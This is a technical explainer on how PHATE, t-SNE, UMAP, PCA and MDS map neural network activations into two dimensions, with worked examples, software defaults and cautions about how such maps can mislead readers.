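# PHATE, t-SNE and UMAP maps of neural network representations: how they work and how they mislead

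## What is being mapped, and why draw it in two dimensions?

PHATE, t-SNE and UMAP draw high-dimensional data as points on a flat map. Biologists use them on cells, with measurements of thousands of genes for each cell, and neural network researchers use them to look inside a network. A neural network passes its input, such as a sentence or a picture, through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation or activation vector. Nobody can picture a thousand coordinates at once, so a map gives each list just two. A reader can then view many thousands of inputs together and see which ones lie close to one another.

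t-SNE dates from 2008, UMAP from 2018 and PHATE from 2019, but the practice is older. The earliest two-dimensional plot of principal components that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues identify in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), appeared in 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles, with the larger females apart from the males. (Statisticians often call the map itself an "embedding".) The case for drawing such pictures rests on what people notice in them without having looked for it. The statistician John Tukey wrote that "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated", and de Bodt and colleagues give examples from their own work, among them a map of paper abstracts on which retracted papers sat together in clusters. Maps also expose mundane faults such as wrong labels and duplicated samples.

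### The table behind the map

Every map starts from a table with one row per point. To build it, the researcher runs a chosen set of inputs through the network and records the numbers at one layer. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), for example, each row for the language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers.

Even for a single input, researchers must choose which representations to plot. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token with a separate vector at each layer. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, recorded all of these vectors for short questions put to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so a 20-token question yields 320 vectors. Their main plot uses only the last token's vector at layer 13. Plotting every token instead would make each point represent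 a token in its context rather than a whole question. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) plots the vectors from successive stages of the network as separate points, which shows paths through the model.

The points can also be hidden units or learned features instead of inputs. If we transpose the table, each row describes one hidden unit (one of the network's coordinates) by its values across all the inputs. Two units then lie close together if they respond similarly, and the map does not show which inputs resemble each other. Researchers obtain learned features by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs each representation from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compare such features by the angle between their directions. A map built on that comparison would show which features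 point in similar directions, not which are active on the same text.

Points can also come from training checkpoints, the saved states of a network at different moments of its training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on six datasets in turn, each about different made-up names, and plotted the average representation of each dataset after each stage. The points show how each dataset's average representation moves during training.

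Averaging can hide how much individual inputs vary. *Fresh in memory* is best known for a plot in which six averages, one per dataset, fall on a straight line in the order of training. The individual questions behind those averages form clouds that overlap heavily when plotted, although a simple classifier using the full vectors can tell the first dataset from the last with over 90% accuracy. The straight line is also partly an artifact of the projection, since the six averages are not collinear in the original space. Averaging can still be useful. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), in which a model played many rounds of a game, averages over games because a table of all individual games would have mixed several sources of variation and obscured the round-by-round pattern. But a map of averages supports claims about averages, so readers need to know what each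 row of the data represents to tell which claims the map can support.

### Distances, neighbours and surfaces

The next decision is how to measure the distance between two rows of the table. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two rows as vectors, so it depends on their directions but not their lengths. The two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite order. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a Euclidean distance of about 12.7 but a cosine distance of 0, because they lie in the same direction from the origin. The points (1, 1) and (1, -1) have a Euclidean distance of only 2 but a cosine distance of 1.

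Language model representations often have a few very large coordinates, which can dominate both measures. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 even though only their first coordinates match. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found this effect in language models, where a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine.

Most methods in this field give some distances more weight than others. They first build a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each point to the k points closest to it in the original space, with k set by the user. The links need not be mutual. An outlier has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are, but may not be among the k nearest neighbours of any other point. A cluster is, loosely, a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. There is no agreed definition, and different clustering algorithms will divide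 the same table differently.

The graph matters because many mapping methods assume that the data lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the table has columns. Such a surface, whatever its dimension, is called a manifold. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a scroll occupies three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate a dot on the paper. The distance between two points on a manifold can be measured in a straight line through the surrounding space or along the surface, which gives the geodesic distance. On a ring of radius 1 with a gap of 30 degrees, the two ends are 0.52 apart in a straight line and 5.76 apart along the ring.

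Nobody knows the surface in advance, so methods estimate geodesic distance by adding up short hops along the nearest-neighbour graph. One bad link can ruin the estimate. If k is too large, or a noisy point falls in the gap, the graph joins the two ends of the ring and the estimated distance drops from nearly 6 to about a half. De Bodt and colleagues describe this sensitivity to shortcuts as the main weakness of Isomap, a method from 2000 that maps geodesic distances directly.

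### PCA and the share of variance it keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to turn the table into a map. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions, called the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the table's covariance matrix, and their eigenvalues λ1, λ2, … are the variances along them. A PCA map plots each point's position along the first two components, and the share of variance it keeps is (λ1 + λ2) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

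Suppose a table has variance 3 along its first principal component, 2 along the second and 1 along each of twenty more. The total variance is 25, and a map of the first two components keeps 5, or 20%. The mean squared distance between two points picked at random is twice the total variance, so it is 50 in the original space and 10 on the map. Two points that coincide on the map may be far apart in the other twenty directions.

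In real tables, the first two components can hold even less of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers, and the first two components held 6.6% of the variance. For 3,450 human genotypes the figure was 5.8%. For two datasets of brain cells it was about 49%, but the standard preparation had already reduced tens of thousands of genes to 50 components. The 49% is a share of the variance in those 50, so the share of the original variance would be lower.

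A high share of variance doesn't guarantee a good map either. Delisle and Tan find that in the middle layers of the language models they studied, a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This is caused by what they call massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. A PCA map of such a layer would keep nearly all the variance but mostly show which tokens have these outliers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the problem comes almost entirely from the first token of the text, and leaving that token out of the table cuts the leading component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the leading component's share is 99.7% even without the first token. Anyone who reports explained variance for a language model should say which tokens the table includes.

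The share of variance also depends on which table it is computed from. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies PCA to several hundred averaged vectors, one for each role a chat model had played. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variance among the roles. The components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses. These lower figures measure how much of the variation in the model's everyday activity lies along the differences between roles.

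### MDS and the quantity it minimises

PCA needs the table itself. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) needs only a list of the distances between every pair of points, and it looks for positions on the map whose distances match that list. The metric version minimises a quantity that statisticians call stress. De Leeuw (2024), in *Convergence of SMACOF*, writes it as

stress = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of points, δᵢⱼ is the distance that the map should reproduce, dᵢⱼ is the distance on the map, and wᵢⱼ is a weight, often 1 for every pair. The algorithm starts from some arrangement and moves the points step by step, never letting the stress rise, until it stops improving. It may stop at an arrangement that is only the best in its vicinity.

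The formula counts absolute errors, so a pair that should be 10 apart and lands 9 apart adds as much stress as a pair that should be 1 apart and lands 2 apart, although the second distance has doubled. This is why metric MDS tends to get large distances right at the expense of small ones. *rCOSA* (2016), a paper on clustering software, also notes this tendency. Stress depends only on distances, so rotating the map doesn't change it, and the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning. An older variant, classical MDS, has an exact solution and gives the same map as PCA when the distances are Euclidean.

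Because MDS accepts any distances, the interesting decision is often which ones to use. Isomap applies classical MDS to geodesic distances, and PHATE applies metric MDS to distances derived from random walks on the data. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, the Euclidean distances were all so similar that MDS produced a fuzzy blob.

### The silhouette score

Researchers who see groups on a map commonly want a number for how separate they are, and the usual one is the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced. It needs a distance for every pair of points and a group label for every point. The labels may come from a clustering algorithm or from something the researcher already knew, such as the topic of each prompt. For one point, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own group. Compute its mean distance to the members of each other group in turn, and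 let b be the smallest of these. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 1 and b = 3, the score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. A score near 1 means the point is in a tight group far from the others, a score of 0 means it is on the border between two groups, and a negative score means it is on average closer to another group than to its own. The score for a whole dataset is the mean over its points.

The score depends only on the ratio of a to b. Doubling every distance doesn't change it, but if each group is tightened so that a falls to 0.5 while b stays at 3, the score rises to 0.83. It can be computed from distances in the original space or on a map, and the two can give very different results, so a silhouette score means little unless the reader knows which distances were used.

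No fixed value counts as good, either. In *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering*, Sträng and Dinh (2025) show how to use the distances alone to compute a ceiling that no grouping of a given dataset can exceed. This ceiling is often well below 1. If it is 0.30, a score of 0.29 is close to the best possible. They add that the score can mislead when groups differ greatly in diameter.

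### What the eye takes from a map

Readers tend to trust a map's distances between points, gaps between groups, and group sizes and shapes, because people read nearness on a page as similarity. Each method is designed to preserve only some of these properties. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance and discards the rest. Metric MDS spreads its errors over all pairs and mainly preserves long distances. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours close, but the gap between two clusters on their maps doesn't measure how far apart the clusters were in the original space. PHATE reproduces its own random-walk distances as well as two dimensions allow. Readers can't tell from the map alone which properties a method prioritises, and de Bodt and colleagues cite a user study in which people tended to disregard those priorities and treat the methods as black boxes.

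## How does PHATE turn representations into a map?

PHATE ("potential of heat diffusion for affinity-based transition embedding") is a method for mapping data that contain gradual progressions and branches. Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Visualizing structure and transitions in high-dimensional biological data*, with single-cell biology in mind. A stem cell passes through intermediate states as it becomes a neuron or a heart cell, so measurements of thousands of cells at different moments should trace a path that forks where cells develop into different types. The measurements are noisy, and in the paper's examples PCA blurred the forks while t-SNE broke the paths into pieces. Moon and colleagues wanted a map that removes the noise, shows the branches and progressions, and preserves both the overall arrangement and the fine detail.

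PHATE first measures the distances between points and turns them into affinities. It uses the affinities as the step probabilities of a random walk and runs the walk for several steps. Two points count as close if walks that start from them end up in similar places. Finally, PHATE uses multidimensional scaling (MDS) to place the points in two dimensions so that the distances between them match these new distances as closely as possible.

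Much of the noise in single-cell data comes from the measurement, which misses many of a cell's molecules. Activation vectors have no such measurement error, because the researcher records the numbers that the network computed. Any variation that PHATE smooths away is therefore real variation between inputs, and the researcher has to decide whether it matters.

### Distances

PHATE starts from the distance between every pair of points. It uses Euclidean distance by default, but the user can choose cosine distance or supply precomputed distances.

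The software usually shortens the vectors with principal component analysis before measuring the distances between them. The Python package's source code, *Potential of Heat-diffusion for Affinity-based Trajectory Embedding (PHATE)* (Burkhardt, 2017), sets a default of 100 components, so a representation of 4,096 numbers shrinks to 100. Moon and colleagues kept 20 to 50 components of their cell data, enough to hold about 70% of the variance. For language models, this step won't remove the massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe, so those activations can still dominate the distances.

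Moon and colleagues don't trust the long distances in this table, because the paths that developing cells follow can curve. PHATE keeps only the short distances and rebuilds the long ones by chaining short steps together.

### Affinities

An affinity is a similarity that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance d between points grows. It is usually computed with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(d/ε)²), where the bandwidth ε sets the size of the neighbourhood. A single bandwidth works badly when some regions of the dataset are denser than others. Suppose neighbouring points are 0.1 apart in a dense cluster and 1 apart along a sparse branch. With ε = 0.1, neighbours on the branch have an affinity of exp(−100), which is effectively zero, so the branch breaks into disconnected points. With ε = 1, pairs of points 0.1 and 0.3 apart in the cluster have affinities of 0.99 and 0.91, so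 the kernel hardly distinguishes between the two distances.

PHATE therefore gives each point x its own bandwidth εₖ(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The bandwidth is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. Only the ratio of distance to bandwidth enters the formula, so doubling every distance doesn't change the result. Two network layers whose points have the same arrangement at different scales would give the same map.

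Large bandwidths create a new problem, because the Gaussian has a long tail. Take a point in a sparse region with a bandwidth of 10, and suppose a thousand other points lie 20 away from it. Each has a Gaussian affinity of only 0.018, but together they add up to 18, far more than the point's real neighbours, and the walk would jump straight to them. Moon and colleagues fix this by replacing the exponent 2 with an adjustable number α. They call the result the α-decaying kernel:

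K(x, y) = ½ exp(−(d/εₖ(x))^α) + ½ exp(−(d/εₖ(y))^α)

The two points x and y can have different bandwidths, so the formula averages two terms to make the affinity the same whichever point comes first. Raising α above 2 makes the tail lighter. This table shows the affinity when both points have the same bandwidth.

| Distance divided by bandwidth | α = 2 | α = 10 | α = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
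| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Krishnaswamy Lab's *Visualizing PHATE*, a tutorial from the Yale group that maintains the software, describes the kernel as a "soft" nearest-neighbour graph, in which the weight of a link falls smoothly with distance rather than stopping at a hard cutoff. At the default α of 40, little of this softness remains. According to a comment in the code of graphtools, the library that builds the graph for PHATE, a high enough decay (α) "is basically a binary kernel". graphtools also sets affinities below 0.0001 to zero, which removes links longer than 1.06 bandwidths at α = 40, 1.25 at α = 10, and about 3 at α = 2.

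A small example shows the whole calculation. Put four points A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. With k = 1 every bandwidth is 1, since each point's nearest neighbour is 1 away. With α = 2 the affinity is exp(−d²):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.0183 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.3679 | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.0183 |
| C | 0.0183 | 0.3679 | 1 | 0.3679 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.0183 | 0.3679 | 1 |

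### The diffusion operator

PHATE next divides each affinity by the sum of its row:

P(x, y) = K(x, y) / Σ_z K(x, z)

Each row of P, the diffusion operator, now adds up to 1, so we can read P(x, y) as the probability that a random walker at x steps to y. A's affinities sum to 1.3863, so its row of P is (0.7213, 0.2654, 0.0132, 0.0001). A walker at A stays there 72% of the time and moves to B 27% of the time. B has neighbours on both sides, and its row is (0.2097, 0.5701, 0.2097, 0.0104). P isn't symmetric, since a step from A to B is more likely than a step from B to A.

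To get the probabilities for a walk of t steps, PHATE multiplies the matrix by itself to obtain the power Pᵗ. In the example, a two-step walk from A to C can pause at A, pass through B, go to C at once and stay there, or detour through D. The probability is the sum over these routes:

0.7213 × 0.0132 + 0.2654 × 0.2097 + 0.0132 × 0.5701 + 0.0001 × 0.2654 = 0.0727

The direct step from A to C had a probability of only 0.0132. Most of the increase comes from the route through B, which is how PHATE captures that A and C belong to the same chain. A's full row of P² is (0.5761, 0.3455, 0.0727, 0.0057), and B's is (0.2730, 0.4248, 0.2447, 0.0575).

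Moon and colleagues also use this step to remove noise. Two points have a high t-step probability if many short paths connect them. A stray link adds only a few of the many possible paths, so it has little effect on the probability. Isomap uses only the shortest path between two points, so a single stray link can change the distance it computes.

The eigenvalues of P describe the smoothing more exactly. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of differences between the points shrinks at every step. Broad patterns, such as a contrast between the two ends of a long branch, have eigenvalues near 1, while jagged patterns that change from one point to the next have small eigenvalues. After 28 steps, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.99 keeps 75% of its strength, one with 0.9 keeps 5%, and one with 0.5 has practically vanished. Moon and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which removes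 the high frequencies from a sound.

### How many steps?

The diffusion time t controls the amount of smoothing. If t is too small, the map is still noisy. If t is too large, the smoothing also erases real structure, and Moon and colleagues report that branches merge. After enough steps in a connected graph, a walker's chance of being at any given point no longer depends on where it started, so all the rows of Pᵗ become the same. Just before that happens, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue below 1 outweighs all the others, so the relative distances reflect only that pattern.

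PHATE chooses t by counting, in a soft sense, how many patterns are left. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of P. After t steps they become λᵢᵗ, and dividing each by their sum gives shares ηᵢ(t) that add up to 1. The von Neumann entropy is

H(t) = −Σ ηᵢ(t) log ηᵢ(t)

The entropy is high when many eigenvalues have similar shares and zero when only one eigenvalue remains. In the four-point example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.28 at t = 1, 1.08 at t = 2, 0.69 at t = 5 and 0.40 at t = 10. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of patterns, which falls from 3.6 to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 at these values of t.

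On a large noisy dataset, the entropy falls quickly at first, as the many small eigenvalues drop to near zero, and then slowly, as the large ones decay. Moon and colleagues attribute the fast part to noise and the slow part to signal, and they recommend a t near the bend, or "knee", between the two. To find the knee, the software fits two straight lines to the curve for each candidate t, one before it and one after it, and picks the t with the smallest total error. In the tutorial's run on T cells, it chose t = 28.

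The rule assumes that small eigenvalues correspond to noise, which is reasonable for random measurement error. But a small, very local distinction between inputs can also correspond to small eigenvalues, and the rule then treats it as noise. The automatic choice of t also depends on the dataset, so maps of two layers or two training checkpoints may use different amounts of smoothing. Anyone comparing such maps should report the t used for each or fix one value for all of them.

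### The potential distance

Each point now has a row of Pᵗ, which lists the probability that a walk from that point ends at each point in the dataset. One way to compare two points is to take the Euclidean distance between their rows, which Moon and colleagues call the diffusion distance. The largest probabilities dominate this distance, and they usually belong to the nearest neighbours, so it largely ignores how the two points relate to the rest of the data.

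PHATE takes logarithms first. If pₓᵗ is the row of Pᵗ for point x, the potential distance is

Vᵗ(x, y) = ‖log pₓᵗ − log pᵧᵗ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2. The name comes from physics, where the logarithm of a state's probability is related to its energy.

For A and B at t = 2, the logarithms of the two rows are:

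- A: (−0.551, −1.063, −2.621, −5.173)
- B: (−1.298, −0.856, −1.408, −2.856)

The squared differences are 0.558, 0.043, 1.471 and 5.366. They add up to 7.44, and the square root gives a potential distance of 2.73. The last term, for the distant point D, makes up 72% of the sum. If we skip the logarithms and compare the probabilities directly, D contributes only 2% of the squared distance and A contributes 70%. A walk from B is ten times as likely to reach D as a walk from A, but both probabilities are small, so their difference adds little to the diffusion distance.

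Moon and colleagues give a second reason for the logarithm. When they mapped points from a half circle using diffusion distances, the points bunched up near the two ends, which didn't happen when they used log-transformed probabilities.

The setting called gamma (γ) controls how strongly PHATE compresses the large probabilities. In Burkhardt's code, γ = 1 gives the logarithm and γ = −1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Values in between raise each probability p to a power:

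p^c / c, where c = (1 − γ)/2

At γ = 0 this is 2√p, and as γ approaches 1 the distances approach those from the logarithm. D's share of the squared distance between A and B is 2% at γ = −1, 20% at γ = 0 and 72% at γ = 1. Lowering γ therefore makes the map depend more on close neighbours and less on remote parts of the data.

The sensitivity to small probabilities causes a problem when the graph falls into separate pieces with no links between them. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the code adds 0.0000001 to every probability before taking logarithms. If two such pieces have 500 points each and the walks have spread evenly within each piece, every point has a probability of 0.002 of reaching each member of its own group and zero of reaching the other group. The potential distance between the groups is then 313, however far apart they are in the original space. If the added constant were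 a thousand times smaller, the distance would be 532. The width of the gap between disconnected groups on a PHATE map therefore depends on this constant and isn't evidence of how different the groups are.

A few stray links between the two groups can also greatly reduce the distance between them. If these links let one walk in 200 cross, the distance drops from 313 to 167. Diffusion weakens false links, but the logarithm makes small probabilities matter again, so PHATE protects less well against false links that join otherwise separate regions.

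The distance also sums one term for each point in the dataset. If half of the inputs are near-copies of one prompt, half of the terms measure how likely the walks are to reach that prompt. The choice of inputs therefore affects the distances between all points, including those unrelated to the repeated prompt.

### Drawing the map

The last step is metric MDS, with the potential distances as its targets. PHATE starts from the classical MDS solution and then moves the points to reduce the stress. Diffusion maps use the eigenvectors of P as coordinates. Moon and colleagues chose MDS instead because the eigenvectors tend to put different branches on different axes, so a plot of two of them can miss most of the branches. MDS fits all the distances as closely as it can in two dimensions.

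For the four points, the potential distances at t = 2 are 2.73 for A to B and C to D, 2.34 for B to C, 4.85 for A to C and B to D, and 6.90 for A to D. A two-dimensional map can reproduce all six almost perfectly, but a one-dimensional map can't, because the distances from A to B, B to C and C to D add up to 7.80, which is more than the 6.90 from A to D. In two dimensions, the points form a shallow arc that bends by about 33 degrees at B and again at C. The original points were evenly spaced on a straight line, so the curve comes from the method.

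With real data, some stress usually remains, so the map distorts the distances. Moon and colleagues write that precise distances between points on two different branches aren't important for many of their uses, as long as a viewer can tell the branches apart. When they looked for clusters or branches by calculation, they ran MDS in more dimensions (ten for their main dataset of stem cells) to keep the distortion small.

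### Landmarks for large datasets

The exact version of PHATE compares every pair of points, and Pᵗ has an entry for each pair. For 1.3 million points, that's about 1.7 trillion entries, which take up about 13.5 terabytes at the usual 8 bytes each. Moon and colleagues put the practical limit of the exact version at around 50,000 points.

For larger datasets they use a smaller set of landmarks. The software divides the points into 2,000 clusters by default, and each cluster acts as one landmark. The calculation then goes as follows:

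1. Compute the probability of stepping from each point to each landmark, by adding up the probabilities of stepping to the cluster's members.
2. Compute the probability of stepping from each landmark to each point, using the affinities of the cluster's members.
3. Multiply the two matrices to get the probability of going from one landmark to another by way of a point.
4. Raise this 2,000 × 2,000 matrix to the power t, compute the potential distances between landmarks, and map the landmarks with MDS.
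5. Place each original point at the weighted average of the landmarks' positions, with the probabilities from step 1 as weights.

Moon and colleagues report that PHATE with landmarks gives nearly the same result as the exact version, and that the result doesn't depend much on the number of landmarks. Their run on 1.3 million mouse brain cells took two and a half hours.

Each step of the landmark walk goes from landmarks to points and back, so a given t doesn't mean the same thing with landmarks as without them. Because PHATE then places every point at an average of landmark positions, no point can lie outside the region that the landmarks span. An unusual input can stand out only if it is unusual enough to shift a landmark towards it.

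The software switches to landmarks whenever the table has more than 2,000 rows. Neural network researchers can easily exceed that number. For example, recording every token of seven 20-token questions at all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B produces 2,240 rows.

### Defaults, and what the settings do

These are the main defaults in Burkhardt's code. The phateR documentation page *Run PHATE on an input data matrix* lists the same values for the R version.

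| Setting | Name in the code | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, k | knn | 5 |
| Kernel exponent, α | decay | 40 |
| Diffusion time, t | t | automatic, from values below 100 |
| Gamma, γ | gamma | 1 |
| Landmarks | n_landmark | 2,000 |
| Principal components | n_pca | 100 |
| MDS algorithm | mds_solver | stochastic gradient descent |

The latest release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is version 2.0.0, from October 2025. Krishnaswamy Lab's *Releases* lists no change to these values in that version, but it does list a new option to pick landmarks at random, a changed schedule for the MDS algorithm and a warning for disconnected graphs. The warning is useful because the gap between disconnected groups means little.

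PHATE's defaults have changed. An early release used k = 15 and α = 10, while the paper recommends a k of about 5 and an α of about 10. The developers later raised the default α to 40, citing faster computation in their release notes. A higher α makes the kernel's cutoff sharper, which leaves fewer links to store and process. A user who wants the paper's recommended kernel has to set α by hand.

**Raising k** widens every neighbourhood and adds links to the graph. Thin or sparse branches hold together better, and the map becomes smoother. Past some point, the new links cross real gaps and pull separate groups or branches together. A k that is too small can split a continuous path into disconnected pieces.

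**Raising α** cuts off each point's links to anything beyond its bandwidth. Moon and colleagues recommend fixing α at 10 or more and adjusting k instead, since a large α with a small k can leave too few links. Raising α beyond 40 changes little because the cutoff is already sharp. Lowering it towards 2 brings back the kernel's long tails and lets distant regions blend together.

**Raising t** smooths the data more. Branches become thinner and cleaner, small side branches disappear into larger ones, and eventually the main branches merge too. A clean, thin branch is therefore partly a result of the chosen t. The automatic search for t stops below 100, although an example in the package's documentation sets it to 150 by hand.

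### Claims of robustness

Moon and colleagues claim that PHATE is robust to its settings and gives the same result whatever the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). On measurements of mouse cells that were being reprogrammed into stem cells, they report that maps with t anywhere from 50 to 200 were nearly identical. They also simulated cells with a known structure and checked how well distances on the map agreed with distances along that structure. For α of 10 or more, the agreement was very similar across all the values of k, t and α they tried. It also changed little when they kept only half of the points.

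These results support the claim within limits. The agreement score covers all pairs of points, so it mostly reflects the broad layout, and a small branch could appear or vanish without changing it much. The paper also warns that a t well outside the recommended range gives noisy or merged branches, so the claim of robustness applies only near the knee of the entropy curve. The data were all biological or simulated to look biological, so the results don't show how stable PHATE maps of network representations are. A researcher can easily check this by redrawing the map with a few values of k and t.

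The claim about random seeds needs more caution because the software has changed. Moon and colleagues tested seeds with the exact version of PHATE and an MDS algorithm called SMACOF, which starts from the fixed classical MDS solution. With more than 2,000 points, the current defaults use landmarks, which come from clustering with random starting points, and solve MDS by stochastic gradient descent, which makes random choices as it runs. The package documentation, Krishnaswamy Lab's *PHATE*, describes stochastic gradient descent as much faster than SMACOF but "slightly less optimal". The published test doesn't cover this combination, so it's worth drawing the map with several seeds before interpreting a small feature.

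## How do t-SNE, UMAP and diffusion maps differ from PHATE?

PHATE, t-SNE, UMAP and diffusion maps all begin by turning distances into affinities that are high only for close neighbours. PHATE then runs a long random walk over those affinities, computes a distance between every pair of points from the walk, and uses MDS to match those distances in the map. t-SNE and UMAP normally skip the walk and place neighbours close together, but their objectives only weakly constrain how points that aren't neighbours are arranged. Diffusion maps also use a random walk, but take its eigenvectors as the map's coordinates instead of running MDS.

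### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, built t-SNE ("t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding") on an earlier method called SNE. Let δᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in the original space. The affinity of i for j is

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−δᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−δᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all points except i. We can read it as the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour. The formula resembles a row of PHATE's diffusion operator, but it covers a single step, and a point can't pick itself.

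The user sets a perplexity, and the program finds the bandwidth σᵢ that gives each point that perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the point's probabilities in bits. A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 neighbours has a perplexity of 30, while one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of 2.8. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) reports that most programs default to 30. According to the openTSNE documentation page *Preserving global structure*, low values favour local structure and high values favour global structure.

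The search for σᵢ discards information about density. Suppose two clusters are identical except that distances inside one are ten times larger. As long as each point's neighbours are in its own cluster, the search picks a σᵢ ten times larger for the wider cluster. Both clusters then have the same affinities, so the affinities can't make one cluster larger than the other on the map. PHATE's adaptive bandwidth has the same effect. The t-SNE affinities also stay the same if we add a constant to every squared distance, because the constant cancels in the fraction.

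t-SNE then averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n, where n is the number of points. This gives even an outlier enough total affinity to fix its place on the map. For two points at distance dᵢⱼ on the map, the corresponding quantity is

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

where Z is the sum of w over all pairs. The program starts from some arrangement and moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

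KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points together. A pair of neighbours with p = 0.01 that lands far apart, with q = 0.0001, adds 0.046 to the sum. If we swap the two values, so that a distant pair lands close together, the term is −0.0005. This second error still raises the sum indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for real neighbours. But the effect is small, so t-SNE mainly keeps neighbours together. MDS, as PHATE uses it, penalises an error of a given size equally whether the pair is near or far.

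### The crowding problem

SNE used a Gaussian on the map as well, and its clusters tended to crush together in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. A flat map has too little room at moderate distances. In ten dimensions, the shell between distance 1 and distance 2 from a point has 1,023 times the volume of the ball inside it, but on a flat map the corresponding ring has only three times the area of the disc inside it. If the map shows the nearest neighbours at their proper distances, the moderately distant points don't fit in the ring and have to go much further out. SNE then pulled each of them slightly towards the centre, and together these many small pulls closed the gaps between clusters.

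t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the map with the heavier-tailed curve 1/(1 + d²), a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. A heavy tail lets a moderate distance in the original space correspond to a much longer one on the map. This table shows the effect for 2σᵢ² = 1, leaving out the normalising sums.

| Original distance | Gaussian similarity | Map distance with the same similarity |
|---|---|---|
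| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 90 |

Real maps don't reach the larger values because pairs with tiny affinities carry almost no weight. The table still shows why t-SNE opens up white space between groups that were only moderately far apart. On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE map separated the ten digits almost perfectly, while Isomap's map had large overlaps.

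t-SNE's objective has many local optima, so clusters can get stuck on the wrong side of one another. Early exaggeration reduces this problem by multiplying every pᵢⱼ by a constant at the start of the run. This pulls neighbours into tight clusters and leaves empty space for the clusters to move through. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and modern programs use 12 for the first 250.

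Van der Maaten and Hinton also made a version of t-SNE for large datasets that computes affinities from random walks. It selects a random subset of points, starts walks from each, and stops each walk when it reaches another point in the subset. The affinity pⱼ|ᵢ is the fraction of walks from i that end at j. Like PHATE, this version averages over many paths, but that isn't enough to make the two methods behave alike, because it still uses the t-SNE objective, which favours neighbours.

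### UMAP

UMAP ("uniform manifold approximation and projection") comes with a theory from topology and category theory, but McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, also describe the calculation as building a weighted nearest-neighbour graph and then laying it out. If ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, the link from i to j has the weight

exp(−max(0, δᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

and the program chooses σᵢ so that the weights of i's k links add up to log₂ k. Take k = 4 and neighbours at distances 10, 11, 12 and 13. The weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 would get exactly the same weights. Every point therefore has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, even an outlier whose nearest neighbour is very far away.

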